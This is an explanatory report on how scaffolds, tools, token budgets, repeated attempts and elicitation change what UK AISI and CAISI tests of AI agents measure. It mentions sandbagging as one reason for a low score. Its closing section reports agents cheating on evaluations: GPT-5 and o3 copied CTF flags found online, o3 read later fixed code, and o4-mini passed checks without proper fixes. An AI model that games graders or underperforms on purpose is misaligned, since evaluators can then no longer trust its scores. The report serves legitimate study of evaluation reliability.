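# How scaffolds, tools, prompts and effort change what government tests of AI agents measure

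## What does a government tester run when it tests an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It can run a command on a computer, read the output and choose the next command. Governments test agents to learn, for instance, whether a model could help someone break into a network or could complete long tasks without supervision. The result is usually the percentage of tasks solved, which depends on both the model and the software and rules around it.

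Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, or UK AISI when an American body is also mentioned) is a government organisation founded in 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests models' skills in hacking, chemistry, biology and autonomous work, as well as the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers let it send text to their models and receive replies, sometimes before release or with different safeguards from the public version, but often do not let it fine-tune the models (train them further). It reports its findings to the government and the developers.

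The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name and a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By the autumn of 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It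 had also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, so its public test results carry the older names. The American and British institutes have sometimes worked together, and they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into action. It feeds the model prompts, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and controls when it stops. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes scaffolding as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and error handling that helps the model recover from problems.

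The simplest common design is the ReAct agent, named after a 2023 paper by Shunyu Yao and colleagues. The model writes its reasoning and calls a tool. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation and repeats the process. More elaborate scaffolds add planning stages or a second model that reviews the first model's work.

The tools determine what the agent can act on. In UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, from May 2024, agents had a Python interpreter, a bash shell (for typing commands to a computer) and a way to edit files. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the top of the conversation, describes the model's job, its tools and how to submit an answer.

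Every attempt also has a token budget, which limits the total text the agent may read and write. Tokens are the word fragments that models process. UK AISI allowed 300,000 tokens for tasks that take a skilled person under an hour and 10 million for much longer ones. A ReAct agent can use up its budget quickly because it rereads its history at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. If the tester counts every rereading, the agent has processed about 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens after n turns, so a budget of 300,000 allows 16 full turns, which produce a conversation of only 32,000 tokens. The same budget would allow 150 turns if the tester counted only new text.

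Finally, the tester decides whether the agent may answer once or many times, and whether the agent learns that an answer was wrong. The tester also chooses whether to score answers by exact match against a known string, or to have them judged by a human expert or by another model with a marking guide.

### One attempt, step by step

Much government testing of agents uses capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security exercises in which the agent must find a hidden string of text called the flag. In an invented example, a folder holds two files, `readme.txt` and `holiday.jpg`. `holiday.jpg` is actually a zip archive, and `readme.txt` contains its password. The archive holds a text file with a single line, `iodj{eoxh-nhwwoh}`. Moving each letter back three places in the alphabet gives the flag, `flag{blue-kettle}`.

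The scaffold sends the system prompt and the task to the model. The tester has already chosen whether the prompt gives the format of the flag and whether it encourages the agent to plan. A model with its safeguards on may mistake the exercise for a real attack and refuse, which ends the attempt before the test can measure the model's skill.

The model writes that it should look around, then outputs a command to list the files. The scaffold runs the command and returns two names. If the model formats the command slightly wrong, one scaffold returns an error message and lets it try again, while a cruder one counts the attempt as a failure.

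Next the agent reads the password in `readme.txt` and prints the supposed picture, which produces pages of unreadable characters. If the scaffold passes all of them to the model, that could use a large part of the budget in one turn. Replacing them with a notice that the output was too long would save tokens but hide the letters PK at the start, a clue that the file is a zip archive. The agent could instead identify the file type with a standard program, if the tester installed it or gave the agent internet access to download it.

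The agent recognises the archive and tries to open it, but must enter a password. In an interactive shell, it can type the password in. A simpler tool sends one command and waits for it to finish, so the agent can't type the password and the command hangs until a time limit stops it. The agent may find a way round this, but that takes more turns. If the conversation has grown long by then, some scaffolds replace its older part with a summary (context compaction), and a poor summary could leave out the password.

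The agent now has `iodj{eoxh-nhwwoh}`, which it submits because the braces make it look like a flag. If the rules allow only one submission, the attempt ends with a score of zero. If they allow several and the agent is told that its answer was wrong (testers call this oracle feedback), it will probably notice the cipher and succeed two turns later. A tester who gives partial credit would record that the agent opened the archive, while one who marks only the final string would not.

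These choices don't change the model, but their effects multiply across the steps of a task. If a task has five steps and the agent gets past each one 80% of the time, independently, it finishes 33% of its attempts (0.8⁵). If a better set-up raises each rate to 95%, it finishes 77%. Real steps are not independent, and an agent can often go back and fix a mistake, but the arithmetic is a reason to expect the set-up to matter more as tasks get longer.

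### Elicitation and repeated attempts

Testers call the work of bringing out what a trained model can do elicitation. In UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, the institute listed five techniques:

- prompts that encourage strategic thinking or break the task into parts
- access to outside tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
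- generating several candidate answers and choosing the best
- placing the model in an agent scaffold
- having several instances of the model criticise or debate each other's work.

The October 2024 list from UK AISI overlapped with this one but also covered fine-tuning, ways to get around a model's safeguards, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. These need more from the developer, and in the same document the institute asked for versions of models without safety training, the ability to switch safeguards off, fine-tuning access, and regular talks with the company staff who know best how to get results from the model.

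The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a casual or default set-up and its score after strong elicitation. UK AISI wrote that, according to research, elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If that is right, two teams could test the same model and report results that look like they came from models a generation apart.

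Because chance enters each attempt, testers repeat them, and they have two common ways of reporting the outcome. The average success rate of a single attempt is pass@1. The share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k independent attempts is pass@k. For a task with a chance p of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Take four tasks on which an agent's chances are 100%, 50%, 10% and zero:

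| Measure | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 100% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| pass@3 | 100% | 87.5% | 27.1% | 0% | 54% |
| pass@10 | 100% | 99.9% | 65.1% | 0% | 66% |

The agent is the same in every row. In its May 2024 results, UK AISI counted a CTF as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded (pass@3), but reported the average over ten runs for short software tasks (pass@1). Pass@k is more informative when an attacker can retry unnoticed and can tell when an attempt has worked, and pass@1 is better when the first failure would raise an alarm.

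### Why a low score is ambiguous

When an agent solves a task, the tester learns that the model can solve it in this set-up, unless the answer leaked or the agent cheated. The tester learns much less from a failure. The model may lack the skill, or it may have refused, run out of tokens, or got stuck on a tool that hung. It may have been unlucky, since an agent that solves a task one time in five will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Or it may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

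The success rate that matters for risk is the model's highest across all the set-ups that some user could build. A tester tries only a handful of set-ups, so the best result is a lower bound on that maximum. However, the estimate can be too high if testers tune an agent on the same tasks they later use to score it, which is why UK AISI kept the tuning tasks separate from the scoring tasks.

A test score is a lower bound on what an agent can do, but showing that an agent falls below a risk threshold requires an upper bound. In its October 2024 document, UK AISI described its work on capability thresholds, which are abilities that indicate potentially severe risk and should trigger protective measures. It wanted eventually to specify in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on some set of tasks. An agent that scores 60% has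 crossed it, whatever the set-up, but an agent that scores 35% is below it only if better elicitation would add less than 15 points, which can't be determined from the score.

UK AISI's tiered testing had the same problem. The institute ran quick automated tests first, and surprising or worrying results triggered one to two weeks of more manual work, including elicitation tailored to the model. A model that did badly in the quick tests because of a poor set-up might never reach the stage where testers would have improved it. The institute described such false negatives as an open question, and wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could.

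That ceiling also depends on the actor, since a criminal gang with programmers can build a good scaffold, while a beginner will type a question into a chat window. UK AISI therefore proposed using prompts from real novices to test for threats from novices, and more specialised elicitation to test for threats from well-resourced attackers.

### Two aims that pull apart

A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should tailor the agent to that model and keep improving it until time runs out. Testing which of two models is stronger requires conditions that are equal in some sense, so the tester usually gives both the same scaffold and budget. The two procedures can rank models differently. Suppose model A solves 40% of the tasks and model B solves 30% in a shared scaffold, but after a week of tailoring the agent to each model, A solves 42% and B solves 45%. Both results are correct,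 but only the scores after tailoring are good evidence of the most each model can do.

In 2024, UK AISI called how much tailored elicitation to do for each model a key question for comparing systems. Its own work has emphasised risk and broad trends. UK AISI says its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is not meant to compare particular models. In the report's appendix, it acknowledges that it may be underestimating the most that agents can do, because it does not maximise the computing power they use during a test and does not always try tailored scaffolds.

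CAISI has more reason to compare models, since its areas of focus include tracking the strategic competition between the US and China, according to a March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026). When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, it judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. These findings imply a lag of six months overall and four months in hacking. An agent that suited one model better than another would distort such estimates. Testers disagree about whether a fair comparison requires identical agents or agents equally well tailored to each model.

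### The first public statements

UK AISI's May 2024 results, for example, cover five models from major companies, identified only by the names of colours. UK AISI gave them 83 public CTFs for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 private ones written by its own experts. The best models solved more than half of the high-school set and struggled with the university set. The Purple and Blue models completed 20–40% of the software tasks that take an expert less than an hour, and none of those that can take four to 20 hours.

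UK AISI had checked whether its ReAct-style scaffold was limiting the models' performance. On GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, the scaffold scored 25%, against 24% for the next best and 32% for the leader. UK AISI concluded that its scaffold was close to the state of the art, which is fair, though a better one evidently existed. The models' score of zero on long tasks is harder to interpret than their other scores. They planned well at first but then failed to test their solutions properly or correct early mistakes, and a different prompt or a reviewing step might have changed this behaviour. The institute said it would try a wider range of scaffolds, including ones with several agents.

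By October its teams had also settled on writing down the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation procedure before receiving a model. They tuned the final prompts and settings once they had access. This makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming result afterwards, while still letting testers adapt to a model they have never seen.

In November 2024, UK AISI opened a bounty for new tests of autonomous agents and offered to buy or license state-of-the-art scaffolds that improved planning, execution and coding. It said good scaffolding was crucial for finding a model's upper limits. The scaffolds had to run in Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software. Because of high interest, the institute extended the first deadline by two weeks, to 14 December, with finished work due by the following March.

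## How much did a better scaffold raise an agent's success?

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes two measurements of the gain from better scaffolding. For one, staff spent two weeks improving the institute's best existing hacking agent. For the other, they compared a minimal programming agent with the best one built outside the institute. The two gains aren't directly comparable because their baselines are so different.

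### Two weeks on a hacking agent

The institute took one leading model, which it did not name, and ran it in two scaffolds on its own hacking tasks. The older scaffold was the best the institute had used until then. Staff built the newer one during two weeks of concentrated experiments, in which they changed:

- the bash tool, so that the agent could interact with more programs
- the system prompts, for example to cover CAPEC, a public catalogue of common attack patterns
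- the agent's architecture, to help it with longer tasks.

The newer agent's success rate was 9.8 percentage points higher than the older one's, according to UK AISI. The tests were run 15 times with the newer agent and 10 times with the older one, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the success rates are averages over the attempts (pass@1).

If the 9.8-point difference refers to the full budget, the older agent succeeded in about 25–30% of its attempts and the newer one in about 35–40%, or roughly a third more often. These ranges are based on the older agent reaching 25% at some budget and the axis of the institute's chart ending at 40%.

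The newer agent also needed only about 13% of the tokens that the older agent needed to reach 25% success. This ratio applies only at that success rate. It could differ at 15%, and at 35% there may be no ratio, because the older agent may never have reached that rate at any budget the institute tried. The saving matters most in tests with tight token limits, where an inefficient agent runs out of tokens on tasks that it could have finished.

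This experiment shows that a specialist team with a scaffold it already considered good could still raise the agent's success rate by almost ten points in two weeks. This supports UK AISI's warning that its tests may underestimate what agents can do. The experiment does not measure the elicitation gap, because nobody ran the model in a casual or default set-up. The baseline already included whatever the institute's staff had learned from earlier tuning, so the gain over a bare agent would probably have been larger.

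It is less clear whether the gain holds on tasks the staff had not seen. The report's main text and a note in the margin of the UK AISI chart both place the improvement on the institute's "development set", the tasks used for tuning. A prompt about attack patterns, for instance, will help more on those tasks if the staff chose the patterns after watching the agent fail. The chart's caption, however, mentions two weeks of experiments on "a separate development task set", which implies that the chart's scores came from other tasks. If so, the gain did carry over to unseen tasks. The report does not reconcile the two descriptions, so the 9.8 points should count as a gain on the institute's hacking tasks that may or may not extend to new ones. The repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck on each task, but they can't show how the agent would do on different tasks.

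The experiment also can't show which change helped. UK AISI wrote that "enhanced access to tools, via better model scaffolding, consistently improves performance" on its hacking tests, but its staff changed the prompts and the architecture along with the tool. To separate the three, they would have had to test all eight combinations, or at least remove each change in turn and measure the loss. Even then, the separate gains might not sum to the total, because one change can depend on another. A shell that can handle passwords helps little if the agent gives up early, and the ability to persist for hours helps little if every interactive program hangs. The result also came from one unnamed model, so "consistently" is a strong word for it.

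### From a minimal agent to the best available

The other comparison comes closer to comparing casual effort with strong effort. It uses SWE-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent receives the code of an open-source project and a real problem reported on GitHub, and must fix the problem. UK AISI plotted the scores of the strongest model of each period, both in a simple ReAct agent and in the best scaffold that outside developers had built for it by then. The agents with the best scaffolds stayed ahead throughout. A newly released model in the simple agent did not match the best agent built on the previous generation of models, so for a while good scaffolding raised scores on this benchmark more than a new model did.

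The gap was widest in late 2024, when, according to UK AISI, scaffolding gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". This could mean a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If a simple agent solves 20% of the tasks, a relative increase of 40% takes it to 28%, while an increase of 40 percentage points takes it to 60%. Percentage points are more likely, because the chart's vertical axis is the success rate and the sentence describes the largest distance between two lines on it. UK AISI also printed the hacking agent's gain of 9.8 percentage points as "9.8%".

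Outside figures also fit the percentage-point reading somewhat better. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, quotes a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues that compared low and high elicitation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. The score rose from 33% to 62.2%, a gain of 29 percentage points, or 88% in relative terms. Neither matches the institute's "almost 40%", but 29 is closer than 88. None of this proves that the institute meant percentage points, so anyone who reuses its figure should say which meaning they assume.

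Either way, the figure compares an agent that nobody had spent much effort on with the winning agent from many teams competing on a public benchmark. Those teams could study the tasks and adjust their agents for months, so some of their advantage would probably disappear on private tasks like those government testers use.

The gap between the two lines narrowed after late 2024. UK AISI offered three explanations and did not choose between them. First, scaffolds may matter less as models improve. The institute noted that newer models, which reason step by step before acting, can keep track of context and break down problems, which elaborate scaffolds used to do for them. Second, the results may be saturated, since two agents that solve nearly everything can't differ much in their success rates. For example, a scaffold that multiplies the odds of success by four raises a 20% chance to 50%,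 a gain of 30 points, but raises a 90% chance to only 97%, a gain of seven. Third, outside developers need time to build an agent around a new model, so a fast run of releases would narrow the gap until those developers caught up.

If models now supply their own planning, a simple agent gives a government tester a nearly complete picture of what they can do. But if the benchmark is saturated or the developers are late, the gap still exists on harder tasks and the tester can't see it. The institute considered it possible that scaffolding "remains a key factor in pushing the frontier forward".

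### Do better models need less scaffolding?

Studies from outside government have had mixed results, partly because each group started from a different agent. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, published one of the early measurements in March 2024. It tested versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 195 tasks in 12 groups, which included fixing servers, writing small programs and answering research questions (METR, 2024). METR had not developed its agents on any of these tasks. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had stopped rising by that point.

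The raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks in a basic agent with only bash and Python. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% in the same agent. METR then improved the scaffold in stages. It adopted OpenAI's format for tool calls, then added tools for browsing, file editing and vision. Finally, it had the model propose eight possible actions at each step and used a second model, which it had trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best one. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%. Each score had a margin of about six points, and METR did not find the improvement statistically significant.

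At that time, the developer's own training of the model raised success about three times as much (26 points before rounding) as METR's scaffolding did (eight points). METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its model has been trained competently for this kind of work, though it expected that substantial improvements remained. It also noted that it had chosen some tasks because a similar agent could sometimes solve them, which made differences between agents more likely to show. METR's eight points are close to UK AISI's 9.8, and both are gains over a competent agent.

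METR's scaffolding would have shown a larger gain if the starting point had been worse. METR also ran two ready-made agents of the period, AutoGPT and a ReAct agent built with LangChain, on the same model. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent, even after METR had adapted them to its system. The LangChain agent performed very poorly until METR added its own handling of long outputs and hanging commands. If a tester had switched from a free scaffold like these to METR's best one, most of the gain would have come from fixing things that should have worked in the first place.

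Two years later, METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared programming agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI with METR's own default scaffolds. Each company can design its agent around its own models and train the models to work in it, so Claude Code and Codex are natural candidates for the strongest scaffold available. METR's defaults were ReAct and the slightly more complicated Triframe, in which an advisor contributes before every action. The paper measured time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. For Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, neither company's product beat METR's defaults. This supports the idea that simple agents have caught up, at least for software tasks and for these two models.

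Yet Claude Code can look much stronger against a different baseline. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models on eight benchmarks and usually runs a model in more than one scaffold. They found that Claude models performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, where the usual comparison was a generalist agent that takes every action, even searching the web, by writing Python code. METR also used different tasks and models, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But a claim that Claude Code improves performance is incomplete unless it names the scaffold used for comparison.

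Gundlach and colleagues found that most scaffolds made for a particular benchmark raised accuracy compared with the generalist scaffold. In the most extreme cases, a model reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price, a far bigger saving than the 7.7-fold reduction in tokens at UK AISI. They warned that such scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. The benefit also depends on the model. On GAIA, switching to a specialised research agent helped some models and hurt others, while a scaffold for scientific programming that lets the model debug its own code made all the models cheaper to run and more accurate.

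Starace published the most controlled of these comparisons in June 2026, also using GAIA, whose questions require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace used UK AISI's Inspect software to run five models in three scaffolds on 53 easier questions (level 1) and 86 harder ones (level 2), with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was a standard ReAct agent. The second had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out in a fresh conversation. The third and most elaborate divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that reviewed progress and could ask for changes.

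One of the predictions Starace wrote down in advance was that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. A fault in Anthropic's web tool spoiled some runs of the Claude models, so Starace calculated the results with and without them.

| Model | Level 1, faulty runs left out | Level 2, faulty runs counted as failures | Level 2, faulty runs left out |
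|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The prediction held within the Claude family on the easier questions, where Haiku, the smallest model, depended most on its scaffold and Opus, the largest, depended least. It failed on the harder questions, where Opus scored 56% in the ReAct agent and 84% in the agent with a planner, an actor and a rater, the largest gap in the study. Saturation would produce this pattern, because Opus already answers most of the easier questions in any scaffold, which leaves a better scaffold more room to raise its score on the harder ones.

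The 28-point gap needs several corrections before anyone applies it elsewhere. Nearly a fifth of Opus's level 2 runs in that elaborate scaffold did not finish, almost all because of the web fault. If the questions that triggered the fault were harder than average, leaving them out overstates the scaffold's success, and the real gap is between 14 and 28 points. The ReAct agent also had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor, so part of the gap could come from the tools rather than from the planning and reviewing.

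Only the comparison between the two structured scaffolds avoids this problem, because they shared the same tools. Gemini solved 86% of the level 2 questions with the scaffold that planned first and then executed, and 75% with the planner, actor and rater. So an 11-point gap can come from the agent's structure alone. More structure did not reliably help, since Gemini did better with the simpler scaffold. Before Starace removed the faulty runs, Haiku solved 23% of the easier questions with the plan-first agent, as much as 23 points less than with its other scaffolds.

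Starace also ran all the models with their reasoning modes switched off, to control costs. This is probably the most important limitation for the question of convergence. If new models need less scaffolding because they plan and check their work while reasoning, then switching reasoning off removes what was supposed to replace the scaffold. The GAIA results are good evidence that a scaffold can shift a strong model's score by ten points or more, but weaker evidence about the same models with reasoning on, which is how most people would run them.

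The small gaps in the table also mean less than they seem to. Each gap is the best scaffold's score minus the worst's, which can't be negative, so three equally good scaffolds would still show a gap of a few points by chance. GPT-5.5's gaps of four and six points may be little more than chance.

### When the scaffold throws away the model's reasoning

The largest differences came from changing what the model retains between requests, which is much simpler than adding planning or reviewing. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must work out, and the score depends on both finishing and using few actions. ARC Prize, which runs it, tests models in two set-ups. In the standard one, the model can keep notes that it chooses to write, but its hidden reasoning is lost between requests. The other, called the provider adapter, keeps that reasoning and compacts the conversation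 when it gets long, using features that the model's developer built for this purpose.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of one OpenAI model in both set-ups at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
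| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly affected the score. In the standard set-up, more effort mostly raised the score, but even at maximum effort the model scored 34 points below its worst result with the adapter. At maximum effort, the test cost about $26,000 in the standard set-up and $17,000 with the adapter. In the games the model solved in both set-ups, the adapter cut total tokens by 49%.

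The gap was smaller for the next version of the model. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reported the 100% score. A reader who saw only the standard score would think the model still could not solve almost a third of the benchmark.

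OpenAI designed its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, but the standard set-up discards it. The baseline is therefore below what a customer gets by using the features the developer provides, and it would be misleading to credit these 30 points to clever scaffolding. Losing the reasoning hurt the score of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even more. It scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI published a better score from its own set-up and argued that a benchmark always measures the technical arrangements together with the model. ARC Prize replied that only a standard approach without company-specific settings gives a fair comparison.

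Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of the score. ARC Prize decided to publish both scores from then on, with labels. For a government tester who wants to know the most that a model can do, the adapter score is the relevant one, since an attacker would have no reason to switch the model's memory off. The case also shows that testers can sometimes find a large scaffold effect without weeks of expert work, by checking whether the scaffold discards something that the model relies on.

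### Where "five to twenty times" comes from

All the gains so far are differences in scores, and ten points on hacking tasks are hard to compare with ten points on web research. UK AISI relied on a more general measure when it compared elicitation with a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Those figures very probably come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 review by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, whose abstract has matching numbers.

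The review measures improvements, such as a better prompt or a new tool, by their compute-equivalent gain. This is the amount of computing needed to train a model that reaches the same benchmark score without the improvement, divided by the amount used to train the model that has it. If a model with a web browser does as well as a model without one that took five times as much computing to train, the browser's gain is 5.

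Using only results from other papers, Davidson and colleagues looked for cases in which a small model with an improvement beat a large model without it. For example, Toolformer, a model that can use a calculator and a search engine, did better than GPT-3 on several kinds of question, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train. On those questions, the gain from the tools was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. The same tools did not help significantly with translation.

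Most of the estimates are lower bounds. According to the abstract, most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. UK AISI turned these two minimums into a range with an upper limit. The estimates themselves vary much more widely, from no gain on some tasks to more than 3,900-fold for training a model to follow instructions, as rated by human judges.

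Only one estimate in the review's summary concerns an agent. This agent, LATS, explores several possible actions, judges the results and learns from failed attempts. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 running in LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much computing to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to increasing training computing more than tenfold. However, LATS also used roughly 80 times as much computing to solve each problem.

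On a second benchmark, a set of questions that require several facts, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, so Davidson and colleagues assumed that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points. LATS scored 71 and a ReAct agent 32, a difference of 39 points. Under that assumption, the difference is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. Davidson and colleagues called this estimate very uncertain because it rests on a straight line through two points.

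The same formula reveals little about UK AISI's hacking agent because the result depends heavily on the assumed effect of more training compute. If ten times as much compute would raise the score on those tasks by 15 points, the 9.8-point improvement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(9.8/15), or 4.5. The factor is 2.1 if the score would rise by 30 points, and 91 if it would rise by only five. A large factor can mean that the scaffold is excellent, or just that additional training does little for this kind of task.

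A language model without a scaffold can't run a command or open a file, so no amount of additional training would let it complete a hacking task on its own, and C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged this and declined to give estimates for most scaffolds. They suggested comparing one agent with another instead, but found little data for this in 2023.

Companies now routinely use several of the review's techniques when they build a model, including step-by-step reasoning, tool use and training to follow instructions. A model from 2026 already includes those gains, so a tester can't get them again by elicitation. The comparison also needs a recent model that lacks these improvements and differs only in the amount of computing, and such models have become hard to find.

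The review is still good evidence that, up to 2023, cheap techniques applied after training could improve performance on some tasks as much as a much larger training run. But it doesn't show how many points a better scaffold would add to a current agent. The direct experiments are a better guide to that. In those that started from a competent agent with its normal features switched on, the gain was about ten points or less, or too small to detect.

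## How did tools and internet access change the scores?

A tool can change what a task measures as well as how often an agent completes it. With a command line, an agent can test its own work, so a programming task also measures how well it corrects its mistakes. Suppose a model's first draft of a program works 40% of the time, and each attempt to repair a faulty draft succeeds half the time once the model sees the error message. The model scores 40% if it can't run code. With a command line and enough tokens for two repair attempts, it scores 85%, because only a quarter of the faulty drafts are still faulty after both.

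With web search, instead of recalling a fact from its training, a model has to find a page that contains the fact, recognise it and use it correctly. This can help a great deal with long or obscure details, but much less with problems that are hard because of the reasoning they require.

Testers often give models the tools a person doing the same work would have. In its May 2024 tests, UK AISI added software made for solving CTFs when it ran the harder, university-level challenges, because human competitors have such software too. If the software helped, the gap between the models' high-school and university scores understates how much harder the university challenges were.

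### Biological design with search and specialist software

In one set of tests in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, agents had to design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering. UK AISI gave the agents tools such as web search and software for analysing biological data. In the easier version, the agents received the database keys of the DNA sequences they needed and only had to query the database correctly. In the harder version, they had to work out which sequences they needed and how to get them.

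By late 2025, models could retrieve sequences from online databases even when the instructions were general. They still struggled to complete a whole plasmid design, for example because they put the sequences in the wrong order. UK AISI thought AI might shorten plasmid design from weeks to days, mainly because agents can gather information from several sources, combine it and use specialist software.

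That explanation is plausible, since a model is unlikely to remember long DNA sequences letter by letter. But the plasmid results include no scores for the same models without the tools, so they don't show how much the tools contributed. Center for AI Policy's *Bio risks and broken guardrails* summarises an earlier government test in which an Anthropic model with bioinformatics tools matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. That result doesn't separate the tools' contribution from the model's either. Nor does the experiment on UK AISI's hacking agent isolate the effect of tools, because staff changed the bash tool and the prompts at the same time.

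None of these results isolates the effect of tools. A tester would need to run the same model on the same tasks with and without a tool, changing nothing else. UK AISI has made a comparison of this kind for people. Non-experts who used leading AI models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate with AI.

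### Agents that looked up the answer

Tools can also raise a score without showing the skill the tester wants to measure. In 2025, CAISI built an AI-based tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and people checked every successful case it reported. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the tester implemented it. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or meaning to deceive anyone.

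Hamin and Edelman divide cases of cheating into two types. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. The table combines CAISI's published counts with the overall rates from Hamin and Edelman.

| Test | What the agents did | Successful cases found | Share of all attempts |
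|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Read a later version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Passed the checks without a proper fix | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (15 tasks) | Caused the required effect without the intended vulnerability | Several models, including Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o | 4.8% |

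Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions, and people often publish their solutions afterwards. GPT-5 and o3 used their command-line and Python tools to find these solutions online, and in some cases copied the flag directly. CAISI found no successful case of this among the other nine models it checked. Three passes gained this way add 7.5 percentage points to the score of a model that tries each of the 40 tasks once, but 0.75 points if it tries each task ten times.

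The problems in SWE-bench Verified are also old, so the corrected code is usually available online. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. In some runs, o3 used this access to read the current code on GitHub, or installed the newest version of the library and read the solution there. The rates in the table are averages across five models, each of which tried every task once. o3's two cases are 0.4% of its attempts, and o4-mini's five are 1%. The cheating CAISI found therefore raised no model's score on this benchmark by more than about one percentage point.

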